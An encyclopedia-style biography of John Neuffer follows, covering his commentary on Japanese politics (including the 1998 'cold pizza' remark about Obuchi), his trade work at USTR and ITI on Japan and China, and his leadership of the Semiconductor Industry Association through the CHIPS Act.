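# John Neuffer: from Japanese politics and trade policy to the Semiconductor Industry Association

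## His career in outline and his years as a political analyst in Tokyo

John Neuffer is an American trade-policy specialist who ran the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) from January 2015 until 2026. SIA is the Washington trade association that US chip companies fund to represent them before governments. As its president, he argued in public about export controls on AI chips, the processors that do the heavy computation needed to train and run AI models. Export controls forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so, usually for national security.

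Neuffer joined the semiconductor industry late in his career. For most of the 1990s he worked in Tokyo, where he wrote about Japanese party politics. He then joined the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates US trade agreements, and later the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association of technology companies.

| Years | Employer | Post |
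|---|---|---|
| about 1991 to about 2000 | Mitsui Kaijyo Research Institute, Tokyo | Senior research fellow and political analyst |
| about 2000 to 2007 | USTR | Deputy Assistant US Trade Representative for Japan, then for Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies |
| 2007 to 2014 | ITI | Head of global policy |
| 2015 to 2026 | SIA | President and chief executive |

The dates in the first row, and the start of the second, are inferences, because his official biographies give the length of each early job but not the years. According to the biography that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published in 2011, he spent nine years at the Mitsui institute, then worked at USTR for two years on APEC affairs and more than five on Japan, and joined ITI in 2007. Counting back from 2007 puts his move to Washington at about 2000 and his start at the institute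 at about 1991. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *John Neuffer Named President & CEO of SIA* (2014) adds that he lived and worked in Japan for 11 years before USTR, so he probably arrived around 1989. These dates assume no gaps between jobs, and any of them could be off by a year or so. The end of his career is more certain, because SIA announced in January 2026 that he would retire in the middle of that year, according to Circuits Assembly's *John Neuffer to Retire as SIA President and CEO* (2026).

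### An American analyst of Japanese politics

"Kaijyo" is Japanese for "marine", and the English-language press called Neuffer's employer the Mitsui Marine Research Institute. He published a newsletter there on Japanese politics and policy, and wrote regular commentary for the Asian Wall Street Journal, the financial website TheStreet.com and Newsweek Japan. His official biographies call the newsletter widely read and Neuffer a leading commentator. Such biographies flatter their subjects, but foreign correspondents did seek quotes from him, and he could follow the politics in Japanese.

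Two of those three outlets served investors and business people, who had good reason to care about Japanese party politics in the late 1990s. Japan's economy was the world's second largest and had been stagnant for most of a decade. In *The Art of Survival*, an April 1999 profile for TIME, Tim Larimer put the banks' bad loans at an estimated $600 billion and the public debt at 111% of GDP. Whether the government would do anything about the banks depended largely on who led the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). The party had governed more or less continuously since 1955, apart from ten months in the early 1990s, and the serious contests were among its own factions. An analyst in Neuffer's position therefore mostly explained to outsiders how rivalries among a few hundred LDP politicians were likely to develop.

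### The contest of July 1998

The episode that made him briefly famous began with an election on 12 July 1998 for half of the 252 seats in the upper house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The LDP won 44. It had held 61 and had hoped for 69, which would have given it a majority, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fall of Hashimoto Reverberates in Japan and Around World*. Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto confirmed the next day that he would resign. The LDP still controlled the lower house, whose choice of prime minister prevails when the two houses disagree, so the party's next leader would become prime minister.

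Only 413 people would make that choice, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *World Watches as Japan Plays Insider Politics*, from 22 July. They were the party's members of parliament and its leaders from the 47 prefectures, and they would vote by secret ballot, which left them free to ignore their factions' instructions.

Keizo Obuchi, the foreign minister, was the front-runner. He was 61, led the largest faction and had spent his career as a backstage mediator. Seiroku Kajiyama, a former cabinet member from the same faction, said his mission was to expose the banks' bad loans, and he was the candidate the financial markets preferred. Junichiro Koizumi, the health minister, was younger and better on television. He led the public opinion polls but had little support inside the party. All three promised reform and tax cuts, and their policies were so similar that the race was mainly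 about style, Obuchi's weakest area.

Neuffer told the press that Obuchi had "all the pizazz of cold pizza". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Obuchi, Japan's Mr. Inside, Must Win Over Outsiders*, the Japanese media trumpeted the line. The Los Angeles Times attributed it only to "an American political analyst". The Christian Science Monitor called it a widely quoted comment without naming its source, though the same article quoted Neuffer by name on other matters. TIME identified him as the source the following spring, as did Obuchi himself.

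The remark was in circulation by 22 July, two days before the party voted and eight days before Obuchi became prime minister, so Neuffer was judging him as a candidate. Some later accounts wrongly date it to Obuchi's arrival in office.

Obuchi responded by ordering a pizza for the journalists waiting outside his home and telling them not to let it get cold, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Christian Science Monitor reported instead that he invited them over and served the slices himself. The Monitor also reported that the comment had stung him, but Larimer, writing nine months later, thought it revealing that he had not bristled.

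Obuchi made a habit of this, which supports Larimer's reading. He telephoned a cartoonist who had lampooned him and thanked him for the caricature. He also left a message of thanks on the answering machine of Shinichi Kitaoka, a political scientist who had criticised how he put his cabinet together. Not everyone in his party was as good-humoured, and the journalist Makoto Sataka was treated less gently than Neuffer. When Sataka made a rude pun on the prime minister's name in a magazine, an LDP official demanded a letter of apology from his editors.

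On 24 July Obuchi won easily, with 225 votes to 102 for Kajiyama and 84 for Koizumi.

### Obuchi's later version

Once in office, Obuchi made use of the pizza image. Before visiting Washington in the spring of 1999, he posed for TIME's Asian edition. Its editor, Don Morrison, recalled bringing a rapidly cooling Domino's pizza to the official residence, where Obuchi agreed to hold it for the photographer. In *The Obuchi-Clinton Summit*, Ayako Doi (1999) wrote that the cover showed the prime minister as a pizza deliveryman, and credited his media handlers with some shrewd preparation for the trip.

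Obuchi also said that Neuffer had taken the judgment back. In TIME's *I'm doing what needs to be done*, an interview from the same weeks, he named Neuffer and said that the analyst had recently come to see him "and told me I'm not a cold pizza after all". In Larimer's profile, Obuchi says Neuffer told him he was not a cold pizza "anymore". "After all" would mean that Neuffer thought he had been wrong in July 1998, whereas "anymore" would mean only that Obuchi had improved since. Both versions are Obuchi's account of a private conversation, and he had an obvious interest in the story. Neuffer probably did visit him and say something gracious, but it is much less clear how much of his analysis he meant to withdraw.

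### How the judgment held up

Taken literally, the remark was about Obuchi's charm, and hardly anyone disagreed with it on that point. Ichita Yamamoto, an LDP member of the upper house, told The Christian Science Monitor during the campaign that Obuchi knew he was not brilliant or dynamic and tried to capitalise on it. Even his admirers later conceded the point. *Boring leader who got Japan moving*, in the South China Morning Post, called him "almost terminally boring" while praising his record.

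But people also took the remark as a forecast that a man this dull would achieve little and soon be gone. CBS News' *Obuchi*, from 2000, put the cold pizza line alongside the critics' view that he lacked the pizazz to last more than a few months, and said flatly that the critics were wrong. Neuffer's words contain no such prediction. Still, he was an analyst describing the front-runner in a leadership race, so readers could reasonably take the remark as a verdict on the candidate's prospects, and the forecast is worth testing too.

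Public opinion moved in Obuchi's favour. Larimer reported that his approval rating rose from an initial 24.5%, the lowest for any prime minister since 1993, to 38.7% in April 1999, a respectable figure given that a record 3 million people were out of work. After Obuchi's death in May 2000, The Japan Times described a similar rise, from under 30% to nearly 50% in the summer of 1999. It dated the start of the recovery to the autumn of 1998, when the government secured a series of measures to deal with the banking crisis.

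Those measures are the strongest evidence against the forecast. Obuchi told TIME that the financial system had been at risk of breaking down, and that two laws he passed through the Diet in response had restored international confidence. Larimer reported that economists were impressed by the $500 billion banking scheme and a further $125 billion of public works. Doi listed similar achievements and added a compromise in the Diet on new defence guidelines with the United States.

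How much of the credit Obuchi deserves is debatable. *The Finance Diet of 1998* (2002), a chapter in *Policymaking in Japan*, a book edited by the political scientist Gerald Curtis, describes that autumn's session, which was dominated by anxiety about the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan. The Diet rejected a government bill, part of what the chapter calls an event without precedent in Japanese parliamentary history. The LDP had lost its chance of an upper-house majority in July and could pass nothing there without help from other parties. So "I passed two relevant laws" leaves out a good deal of bargaining, some of which his government lost. But bargaining from weakness was arguably Obuchi's strength, and a more forceful leader might have passed no law at all. The South China Morning Post's comparison with Hashimoto, who was handsome, confrontational and in its view almost wholly ineffective,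 gives this argument some support.

In the spring of 1999, many people still saw no reform. Larimer opened his profile with the joke that Obuchi had got rid of the powerful Ministry of Finance by changing its name. He complained more seriously that real reform meant wholesale restructuring, with layoffs that would hurt the banks and construction companies the LDP relied on. Russell Jones, an economist at Lehman Brothers in Tokyo, said the economy was sitting on a ledge and would fall once the public spending ran out. Cameron Umetsu of Warburg Dillon Read thought the need to win the next election was driving policy. Doi, who was warmer towards Obuchi than most, reported the same objection, that Obuchi had set up ways of working on the problems but had not yet solved them.

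On this evidence, Neuffer was right about Obuchi's manner, but Obuchi was able to govern despite it. Observers still disagreed about whether his policies amounted to reform when a stroke ended his premiership in April 2000.

### Two less famous comments

Neuffer's other remarks from the same month are more typical of his work. He suggested to The Christian Science Monitor that Kajiyama might be the Lyndon Johnson of Japanese politics. Johnson, US president in the 1960s, had risen through Congress by cajoling and bullying its members. The paper supported the comparison by reporting that Kajiyama had been in politics since 1969, inspired either loyalty or loathing, and had learned politics in a faction famous for under-the-table fund-raising.

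This sketch conveys Kajiyama's temperament well and, like the pizza line, makes an unfamiliar politician vivid in half a sentence. It was less useful as a guide to who could win votes, since Kajiyama lost by more than two to one. Obuchi, by Larimer's account, made at least six or seven phone calls a day to people outside his own political circle, winning support one person at a time. That is closer to how Johnson operated than anything reported of Kajiyama.

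In his second comment, which was serious, Neuffer cited polls that favoured both of Obuchi's rivals and said that choosing Obuchi would leave the LDP "wide open to charges from the opposition that the government is illegitimate". Yamamoto had just taken a show of hands among hotel owners on the southern island of Kyushu and found 60% for Kajiyama, 40% for Koizumi and nobody for Obuchi. Much of what Neuffer said proved correct. When the Diet voted on 30 July, the upper house refused to back Obuchi, and he took office with the support of the lower house alone. His first approval rating, as Larimer reported, was 24.5%. Obuchi's position remained weak until the bank measures passed that autumn and the LDP brought Ichiro Ozawa's Liberal Party into an alliance early in 1999.

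## Opening Asian markets, first for the US government and then for technology companies

For about fourteen years after he left Tokyo, Neuffer's job was to persuade Asian governments to change rules that kept American companies out, first at USTR and then for the member companies of ITI. At USTR he worked mostly on Japan, and his work on China is the best-documented part of his time at ITI. Although the two countries were very different opponents, he took much the same approach to both, looking for people inside the country who already wanted the change and trying to help them win the argument at home.

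### Annual requests to Japan

A Deputy Assistant US Trade Representative ranks three levels below the head of the agency, who is a member of the president's cabinet. The Deputy US Trade Representatives, who have the title of ambassador, rank directly below the head, followed by the Assistant US Trade Representatives, who are each responsible for a region or a subject. Wendy Cutler was the assistant for Japan, Korea and APEC from June 2004, according to the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Wendy Cutler*. So the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission probably overstated Neuffer's role when its biography of him credited him with setting trade policy towards Japan.

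Independent evidence supports its other claim, that he led American delegations. On 6 November 2003 Michael Michalak, the economic minister at the US embassy in Tokyo, introduced him to a Japanese government council as the head of the delegation visiting that week. The Cabinet Office published Michalak's speech, with an English text, as *総合規制改革会議におけるマイケル・マハラック在日米国大使館 経済担当公使の意見表明* (2003).

The delegation had come for the US-Japan Regulatory Reform and Competition Policy Initiative. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi, whom Neuffer had watched lose to Obuchi in 1998, set it up in June 2001, according to the two governments' *Second Report to the Leaders* (2003). The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative described the initiative's yearly cycle when it submitted its recommendations for the fourth round. Each autumn the governments exchanged recommendations, which working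 groups of officials then reviewed. A deputy US Trade Representative and a Japanese deputy foreign minister met early in the new year, and a joint report to the two leaders set out what each government would do. By 2005 the groups covered subjects from telecoms and medical devices to privatisation and company law, and some of them heard from private companies.

Japan had its own requests. In *日米規制改革及び競争政策イニシアティブ 3年目の対話* (2003), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan complained that every visa applicant now needed an interview and that extending a US residence permit took between three months and a year. It also wanted the United States to adopt metric units, and objected that telecoms and energy companies had to file different paperwork in each state where they operated. But the Initiative dealt mainly with deregulation in Japan, which the US government wanted both for its exporters and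 because the Japanese economy had been weak for so long.

Neuffer spoke after Michalak that afternoon. His audience, the Council for Regulatory Reform, advised the government on which rules to abolish, and ministries often resisted its proposals. Michalak had already gone through the American list, from gas and electricity to landing fees at Narita airport. In *総合規制改革会議におけるジョン・ニューファー米国通商代表部 代表補代理の挨拶* (2003), Neuffer stressed two items. He wanted Japan to give the council a stronger mandate, more staff and more money when it came up for renewal the next spring. He also praised the Special Zones for Structural Reform, which promoted local deregulation. He told the members it must be frustrating to see "bureaucratic and political guardians of the status quo" ignore their work.

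As a US trade official, Neuffer asked for a bigger budget for a Japanese advisory council. This unusual request makes sense if the obstacle was ministries that could outlast any foreign delegation. A stronger council would keep pressing for many of the changes American companies wanted, and the pressure would come from Japanese people. But foreign praise can make a reform look like a foreign demand. Neuffer tried to deal with this by calling his request friendly advice. He also said that relations had moved from confrontation to cooperation, except in a few sensitive areas such as agriculture.

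### What NTT charged its rivals

Telephone charges were more contentious. NTT, Japan's dominant carrier, ran the local network and charged rivals an interconnection fee for completing their customers' calls to NTT subscribers. The higher the fee, the harder it was for other carriers, including American ones, to compete on price.

In July 2000, at about the time Neuffer joined USTR, Japan agreed to cut the charge. Over two years, the charge would fall by 50% for regional access and 20% for local access, according to The Japan Times' *USTR welcomes NTT cuts, hopes more are on the way* (2000). Charlene Barshefsky, then the US Trade Representative, put the combined effect at about 35%. In a press release that Washington File (2000) reprinted, she predicted that carriers around the world would save more than $2 billion in two years.

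Less than three years later, Japan planned to let the charge go up again, by as much as 12%. Jon Huntsman, a Deputy US Trade Representative, called the plan "entirely unjustified" after talks in Washington in February 2003, as Gomez (2003) reported. The planned increase was partly due to the fixed costs included in the charge. As callers moved to mobile phones and the internet, NTT had fewer minutes over which to spread those costs, so the cost per minute rose.

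In autumn 2003 the United States asked Japan to change its rules rather than promise percentage cuts, which could not solve that problem. Michalak told the council that Washington wanted Japan to reform how it set interconnection rates so that a monopolist could not distort them. It also wanted a telecoms regulator independent of the ministry and easier court review of the ministry's decisions. He gave Japan credit for its earlier cuts, which he said had helped to unleash broadband over ordinary telephone lines.

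In the joint report of June 2004, Japan endorsed the principle of taking fixed costs out of the interconnection rate, according to the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative, which also listed cuts of up to 55% in the retail price of calling a mobile phone. The new rate had not yet been set. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's text of the report, the telecoms ministry had asked an advisory council only that April how to calculate charges from fiscal 2005. The council also had to decide what to do with the fixed costs, in light of a review of NTT's basic monthly charge. If the costs moved to that charge, NTT's own subscribers would pay them. In its telecoms review the following year, the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (2005) still named Japan among the countries whose coming decisions it would watch.

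Some Americans disagreed with their government's demands. The Cato Institute objected that USTR was pressing Japan to adopt US rules on sharing lines and pricing access. *Exporting Telecommunications Regulation*, an article in the Harvard International Law Journal, pointed out that American experts had argued for more than five years over whether those rules had helped American consumers. It also accused USTR of relying on an implicit threat of trade sanctions, which fits poorly with Neuffer's talk of win-win solutions.

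It is also unclear how much of Japan's opening the Americans caused. Kushida's *Inside the Castle Gates* (2010) traces the arrival of foreign companies in telecoms, banking and insurance mainly to Japan's own politics after its asset bubble burst in 1990, when crises in protected industries made the country willing to invite outsiders in. On that account, the Initiative may have affected the details and timing of reforms, but it did not create the demand for them. Resistance to reform continued. In July 2008, the year after Neuffer left government, US Trade Representative Susan Schwab was still complaining about "defenders of the status quo" (Office of the U.S. Trade Representative, *USTR Schwab Calls for Reinvigoration of Regulatory Reform in Japan*, 2008).

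### Two years on APEC

For his last two years at USTR, Neuffer held the same rank for APEC. He developed US trade policy towards the forum and led American teams in its market-opening negotiations, according to his U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission biography. APEC negotiations produce weaker commitments than trade treaties do. Members decide by consensus and carry out their agreements voluntarily, and nobody can take a member to a tribunal for failing to do so.

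A negotiator can use a non-binding forum such as APEC to get a shared target, a model text for other agreements, or a public endorsement that makes a later refusal embarrassing. These are sometimes useful. In November 1996 APEC's leaders called for a pact to abolish tariffs on information technology, and within weeks ministers at the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to a binding one. This pact, the Information Technology Agreement, became important to Neuffer's next employer.

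### China's product catalogues

Neuffer joined ITI in 2007 as vice president for global policy and later became senior vice president. ITI's members made hardware and software and sold services. China was a huge market for them, but they also met some of their worst trade barriers there.

"Indigenous innovation" became official Chinese policy in a 2006 long-term science plan. One of the plan's targets was to reduce dependence on foreign technology from about 50% to 30% or less by 2020. Segal (2011), in *Chinese Technology Policy and American Innovation*, explained that this figure was spending on imported technology as a share of that spending plus domestic research and development. A country that spends 50 on each is at 50%, and it can fall to 30% by raising its own research spending to about 117, without buying any less from abroad. Neuffer (2011), in *ITI Testimony before the U.S.-China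 Economic and Security Review Commission*, read the target more broadly, to mean that China would import only 30% of the technology it used.

The product catalogues were a more direct threat. In 2009 China announced a national list of products that would get preference when government bodies bought equipment. To qualify, a product had to contain intellectual property that its maker had developed and owned in China, and the maker had to have registered the trademark there first. Segal described a stricter test that allowed no foreign intellectual property. Either version would exclude most American products, because technology companies develop them in several countries. To get a listing, a company would have had to move research, or the rights to its results, to China. According to Segal, China told several companies in April 2010 that they had to hand over the encryption codes for products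 such as smart cards and internet routers to be listed.

Neuffer objected that the rules discriminated against foreign companies and were meant to force them to transfer technology, but he said repeatedly that ITI did not oppose China's wish to innovate. He said no other country made locally owned intellectual property a condition of entering its market, and he worried that others would copy the requirement.

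China's leaders had their own reasons. Segal reported that they were tired of being the "factory to the world" and feared paying high royalties to American and Japanese companies indefinitely. Chinese newspapers complained that a foreign company collected a fee on every mobile phone sold in China because it owned the method for typing Chinese characters on a keypad. The 2006 plan treated reliance on foreign technology as a danger to national security. Ernst (2011), in *Testimony of Dr. Dieter Ernst*, added that the government believed it needed growth of more than 7% or 8% a year to contain social unrest, and that exports could no longer provide that growth. He also thought Washington should acknowledge some Chinese grievances, including American limits on Chinese investment and on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses.

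China gave way on the catalogues fairly quickly. After a summit in January 2011, it promised to separate government purchasing from its innovation policies, and that spring it agreed to eliminate the catalogues. The finance ministry withdrew the main national rules from July, and in November the central government told local authorities to follow. Neuffer attributed the retreat to combined pressure from governments and companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. Segal, who did not represent an industry, also thought Beijing was most likely to back down when several governments and the private sector took the same position.

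### The hearing of June 2011

Neuffer testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, on 15 June 2011, after China had made its promise about the catalogues. He spent much of his testimony explaining why he did not fully trust that promise.

His best example was WAPI, a Chinese standard for wireless security. In December 2003 China announced that every wireless product sold in the country would have to use it, although the rest of the world used Wi-Fi. China kept one algorithm secret, so foreign companies would have had to work with one of 24 licensed Chinese firms. In 2004, after American protests, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. It then brought WAPI back through the approval process for mobile phones. By 2011, Neuffer said, a handset with Wi-Fi could be sold in China only if it also had WAPI. He feared the same would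 happen with a Chinese security chip for computers, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which a few ministries already required.

He was also worried about the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, a set of security rules for critical infrastructure. China had just dropped its demand for domestic intellectual property from its purchasing catalogues, but kept it in the scheme on national security grounds. According to Ernst, China regularly issued a very demanding rule in such cases, then relaxed parts of it and left the rest vague after foreigners and some Chinese exporters complained. Segal compared American policy to a game of whac-a-mole.

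Neuffer was less convincing on the cost to the United States. He cited an estimate by the US International Trade Commission that infringement of intellectual property in China, such as piracy and counterfeiting, had cost American companies about $48 billion in 2009, but this is a different problem from purchasing rules. Ernst noted that the same agency admitted it could not attribute changes in American telecoms trade or employment to indigenous innovation policies. Segal cited a survey of American companies in China, which found that 26% had already lost business because of the policies and 40% expected harm in future. Yet the companies also reported higher revenues and profits, and planned to invest more.

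According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript, commissioner Michael Wessel observed after the opening statements that China sent over 20% of its exports to the United States but took only 5% or 6% of American exports, and asked whether Washington should use that advantage. Neuffer replied that neither country could tell the other what to do. He said ITI's successes over the previous four years had mostly come from meeting repeatedly with Chinese counterparts and explaining why a policy was bad for China. In his written statement, he urged the United States to identify and empower the "Chinese forces of change in government and industry", much as he had tried to do with the council in Tokyo.

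Segal and Ernst also wanted to work with sympathetic Chinese officials and companies, so the approach was not unique to lobbyists. But Segal thought those officials were in the minority and that Chinese policymakers were deeply committed to technological independence. If he was right, persuasion could get rid of a particular rule, but policymakers would keep the same goal and introduce another rule.

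Neuffer plainly took his industry's position on two other questions. Ernst and Segal both argued that design and research benefit from being close to manufacturing, so a country that loses its factories may lose its laboratories too. Neuffer said he did not necessarily agree, because global supply chains worked well with different functions in different countries. When commissioner Richard D'Amato proposed requiring companies to report their investments, technology transfers and job relocations in China to the government, Neuffer answered that this "probably wouldn't be very welcomed by the private sector". He said foreign competitors would not carry the same burden, and he wondered what use the information would be. Ernst had just asked businesses to be more forthcoming with this kind of evidence, and it is hard to see how the government could measure the damage ITI complained of without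 it.

Neuffer also held discussions with Chinese officials through the US Information Technology Office (USITO) in Beijing, which represents American technology companies in China on behalf of several trade associations, including ITI and SIA. He chaired the executive committee of its board in 2011 and 2012, according to USITO's *John Neuffer*, and kept a seat on the four-member committee after he moved to SIA.

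### A seat among the government's advisers

In Washington he also sat on the Industry Trade Advisory Committee for information and communications technology, services and electronic commerce, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's announcement of his appointment. The committee is one of several that grew out of a 1974 law requiring trade negotiators to consult business. The Commerce Secretary and the US Trade Representative choose the members, who are mostly company executives and trade association staff. Members with security clearance may read confidential American negotiating proposals but may not share them.

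Unions, consumer groups and some members of Congress have long complained that this gives business privileged access. Their complaints grew louder during the Trans-Pacific Partnership talks of the early 2010s, when corporate advisers could read draft texts that the public could not. USTR replied that it also had advisers from labour and environmental groups, and that its negotiators needed technical detail that only the industries concerned could supply. The need for technical detail is a good argument, particularly for tariffs on electronics, where a deal can depend on how a customs code describes a component. The argument about other advisers is weaker, because business held most of the seats overall.

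### Removing tariffs on newer technology

The 1996 Information Technology Agreement was by then badly out of date. Its signatories charged no tariffs on computers, telephones and most chips, but they had never expanded the list of products, and much of what the industry now sold had not existed when they wrote it. Talks on expanding the list began in Geneva in 2012.

China was the main difficulty. Countries that join the agreement drop their tariffs on imports from every WTO member, whether or not the exporting country has joined. If China had kept a long list of exceptions, its manufacturers would still have gained duty-free access abroad while foreign ones still paid Chinese tariffs on those products. The other governments suspended the talks in July 2013 because China wanted to exclude too many products. A second attempt failed that November. A year later, President Barack Obama announced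 at the APEC summit in Beijing that the United States and China had settled their differences. The talks stalled again in December 2014, largely over flat-panel displays, which South Korea wanted the agreement to cover.

Negotiators agreed on 201 products in July 2015, and ministers completed the deal in Nairobi that December. The WTO valued annual trade in those products at about $1.3 trillion, roughly a tenth of world trade in goods. The list included medical scanners, satellite navigation equipment and machines for making chips. Multi-component chips, which combine integrated circuits with parts such as sensors in a single package, were the most important addition for SIA's members.

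ITI and SIA had both lobbied for the expansion. Neuffer was responsible for all of ITI's dealings with governments on trade, including this campaign. Brian Toohey, whom he succeeded at SIA, said in SIA's 2014 announcement that the two had worked closely on "a number of key international initiatives", but did not say which. The American and Chinese governments struck the decisive bargain, and the associations probably contributed mainly by telling negotiators which products mattered and keeping up the pressure when talks stalled. By the time ministers met in Nairobi, Neuffer had been running SIA for almost a year.

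## Leading the Semiconductor Industry Association, 2015 to 2026

SIA announced Neuffer's appointment on 2 December 2014, and he started in January 2015. He replaced Brian Toohey, president since 2010, who was leaving for an engineering company in New Hampshire. Brian Krzanich, Intel's chief executive and SIA's chairman, attributed the choice to Neuffer's "extensive trade and tech industry experience", according to SIA. Neuffer had never worked for a chip company, but his experience suited an industry that then mostly wanted governments to open markets. Talks on expanding the Information Technology Agreement were still unfinished. The largest campaign of his tenure, however, was for subsidies to build factories in the United States.

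### Who runs the association

SIA's charter members are companies headquartered in the United States that design or make chips. Foreign chip companies with a significant American presence, suppliers and other interested firms can join in separate membership classes, according to SIA's *Join SIA*. In 2021, only charter members could vote, and they elected the board at an annual meeting, according to SIA's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2022).

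That year the board had 21 voting directors, all unpaid. Neuffer was an officer of the association but not a voting director. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Board of Directors* (2025) lists him alongside 20 people from member companies, 16 of them chief executives. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was represented by its general counsel.

The board's past chair, current chair and vice chair could reward or punish Neuffer directly because they set his raise and bonus. In 2021 his bonus was $431,138, on top of a base salary of $551,473. Neuffer assessed the staff and recommended their pay to the same three people. But the chair changed almost every year while he stayed for nearly twelve years, so he probably had more influence over the association's direction than its formal rules suggest.

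His staff was small. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Team* lists 18 people in 2025, including him, three of whom had export controls among their subjects. SIA's annual revenue rose from $5.9 million in 2015 to $16.0 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Semiconductor Industry Association*, and membership dues made up about four-fifths of the 2021 total. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) reported $500,000 of expenses in a lobbying disclosure filed in April 2025. SIA's influence in Washington came mostly from its members, whose chief executives could get meetings that a lobbyist could not.

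Those members often wanted different things. Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments make chips in their own factories. GlobalFoundries is a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm are "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay foundries, mostly in Taiwan, to make them. A factory subsidy goes directly to the companies with factories and helps the fabless ones only indirectly, if at all. A tariff on imported chips could help an American manufacturer while raising costs for an American designer. SIA advertises itself to prospective members as a "Coalition of Competitors", and it can push hard only for policies that its large members at least tolerate. Neuffer's public statements as president are therefore best read as positions his board could accept, and are weak evidence of his private views.

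### How much of the industry it represented

When SIA hired Neuffer, it said its members accounted for 80% of US semiconductor production. It later put their share of US semiconductor sales at about 95% (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2019). In 2020, SIA said it represented 98% of the US industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2020). The US figure had reached 99% by 2022 (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022), and SIA gave the figures as 99% and nearly two-thirds when Neuffer announced his retirement.

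SIA almost certainly grew, but the rise from 80% to 99% overstates its growth because the measure changed from production to revenue. The two can differ widely in an industry where some of the largest companies produce nothing themselves. If production meant output from a company's own factories, Nvidia and Qualcomm would have added nothing to the 2014 figure and a great deal to the 2026 one. SIA was also careless with the numbers. In its 2021 tax return, filed in May 2022, it still gave its members' share of US sales as nearly 95%.

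The foreign figure is even vaguer, because "nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms" could mean a share of companies or of their revenue. Foreign members widened SIA's contacts and added to its income but did not elect the board.

### The case for subsidising factories

SIA began its argument for what became the CHIPS Act with the fall in the United States' share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020. American capacity had grown over those thirty years, but Asian capacity had grown much faster. American companies still accounted for nearly half of the world's chip sales, because many of them designed chips at home and had them made abroad.

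To explain the decline, SIA commissioned a study from the Boston Consulting Group, which the two published in September 2020. The consultants estimated that building an advanced factory and running it for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. They attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to government incentives and the rest to costs such as labour and construction. They predicted that $50 billion of federal incentives would lead companies to build 19 large factories in the United States over ten years, about twice as many as they otherwise would, and would create some 70,000 jobs.

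A second study with the same firm, in April 2021, added the security argument. Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, so a war or an earthquake there could stop most of the supply. The study did not recommend self-sufficiency, because it estimated that giving each region its own complete supply chain would cost at least $1 trillion and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%.

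This was a change for Neuffer, who at the 2011 hearing had doubted that a country needed factories to keep its research. He was then speaking for ITI, many of whose members bought chips rather than made them. The two positions are compatible if subsidies are meant to reduce the danger of depending on Taiwan, since an efficient supply chain can still be fragile. But SIA also argued that research follows manufacturing, which is much closer to Ernst and Segal's view.

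### From proposal to law

In the spring of 2020, SIA circulated a proposal for $37 billion of federal money for a new factory, aid to states that wanted to attract chip plants, and research. Members of both parties introduced the CHIPS for America Act that June. Congress approved the programme's outline in January 2021 but gave it no money, and SIA spent the next nineteen months seeking funding for it.

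A global chip shortage strengthened SIA's case by idling car plants and making semiconductors front-page news. In May 2021 SIA helped launch the Semiconductors in America Coalition, in which large customers such as Apple, Google and Microsoft joined chip makers in asking for $50 billion. Their support made the request look less self-interested, though they also stood to gain from a cheaper and safer supply. The coalition asked Congress not to steer the new capacity towards any one industry. Carmakers disagreed because they wanted more of the older types of chip they use, and the law eventually set aside $2 billion for those.

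President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022. It provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants and loans for factories | $39 billion |
| Research and development | $11 billion |
| Chips for defence | $2 billion |
| International security and supply chains | $0.5 billion |
| Training workers | $0.2 billion |

Companies also got a tax credit worth 25% of what they invested in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The Congressional Budget Office expected the credit to cost about $24 billion over ten years.

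The bill nearly split SIA's membership. An earlier House proposal would have given the credit to chip design as well, but the final version covered only manufacturing. In July 2022 Reuters reported that some chip companies were considering whether to oppose the bill because it favoured manufacturers such as Intel over designers such as AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. SIA still supported it, and no large member publicly opposed it. Holding the association together was arguably Neuffer's most useful contribution, though outsiders cannot see how he did it.

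The rest of his documented role was mostly public advocacy. He presented SIA's studies, spoke for the association as the bill moved through Congress and welcomed each vote. Chief executives signed the most important letters, and the bill had committed sponsors in both parties. There was also a chip shortage and growing alarm about China, so Congress might have passed something similar even if someone else had led SIA.

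Neuffer's pay rose from $982,611 in 2021 to $1,488,197 in 2022, then fell to $1,148,061 in 2023, according to ProPublica. David Isaacs, who ran SIA's dealings with the government, had an even larger proportional rise in 2022. The pattern looks very much like a bonus for the law's passage, although SIA gave no reason for the increase.

### Objections to the law

Senator Bernie Sanders, the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote against the bill in the Senate, called it corporate welfare for an industry that was already very profitable. Intel alone had earned almost $20 billion in 2021. SIA's best reply is that profits do not determine where a company builds. A rich company will still choose Taiwan over Arizona if Taiwan is 30% cheaper, so a government that wants the factory has to cover some of the difference in cost. This is right, but it justifies subsidies only for factories that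 would otherwise have gone elsewhere. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, before Congress had seen the bill. TSMC may have been counting on subsidies, and nobody can say with confidence how much it would have built without them.

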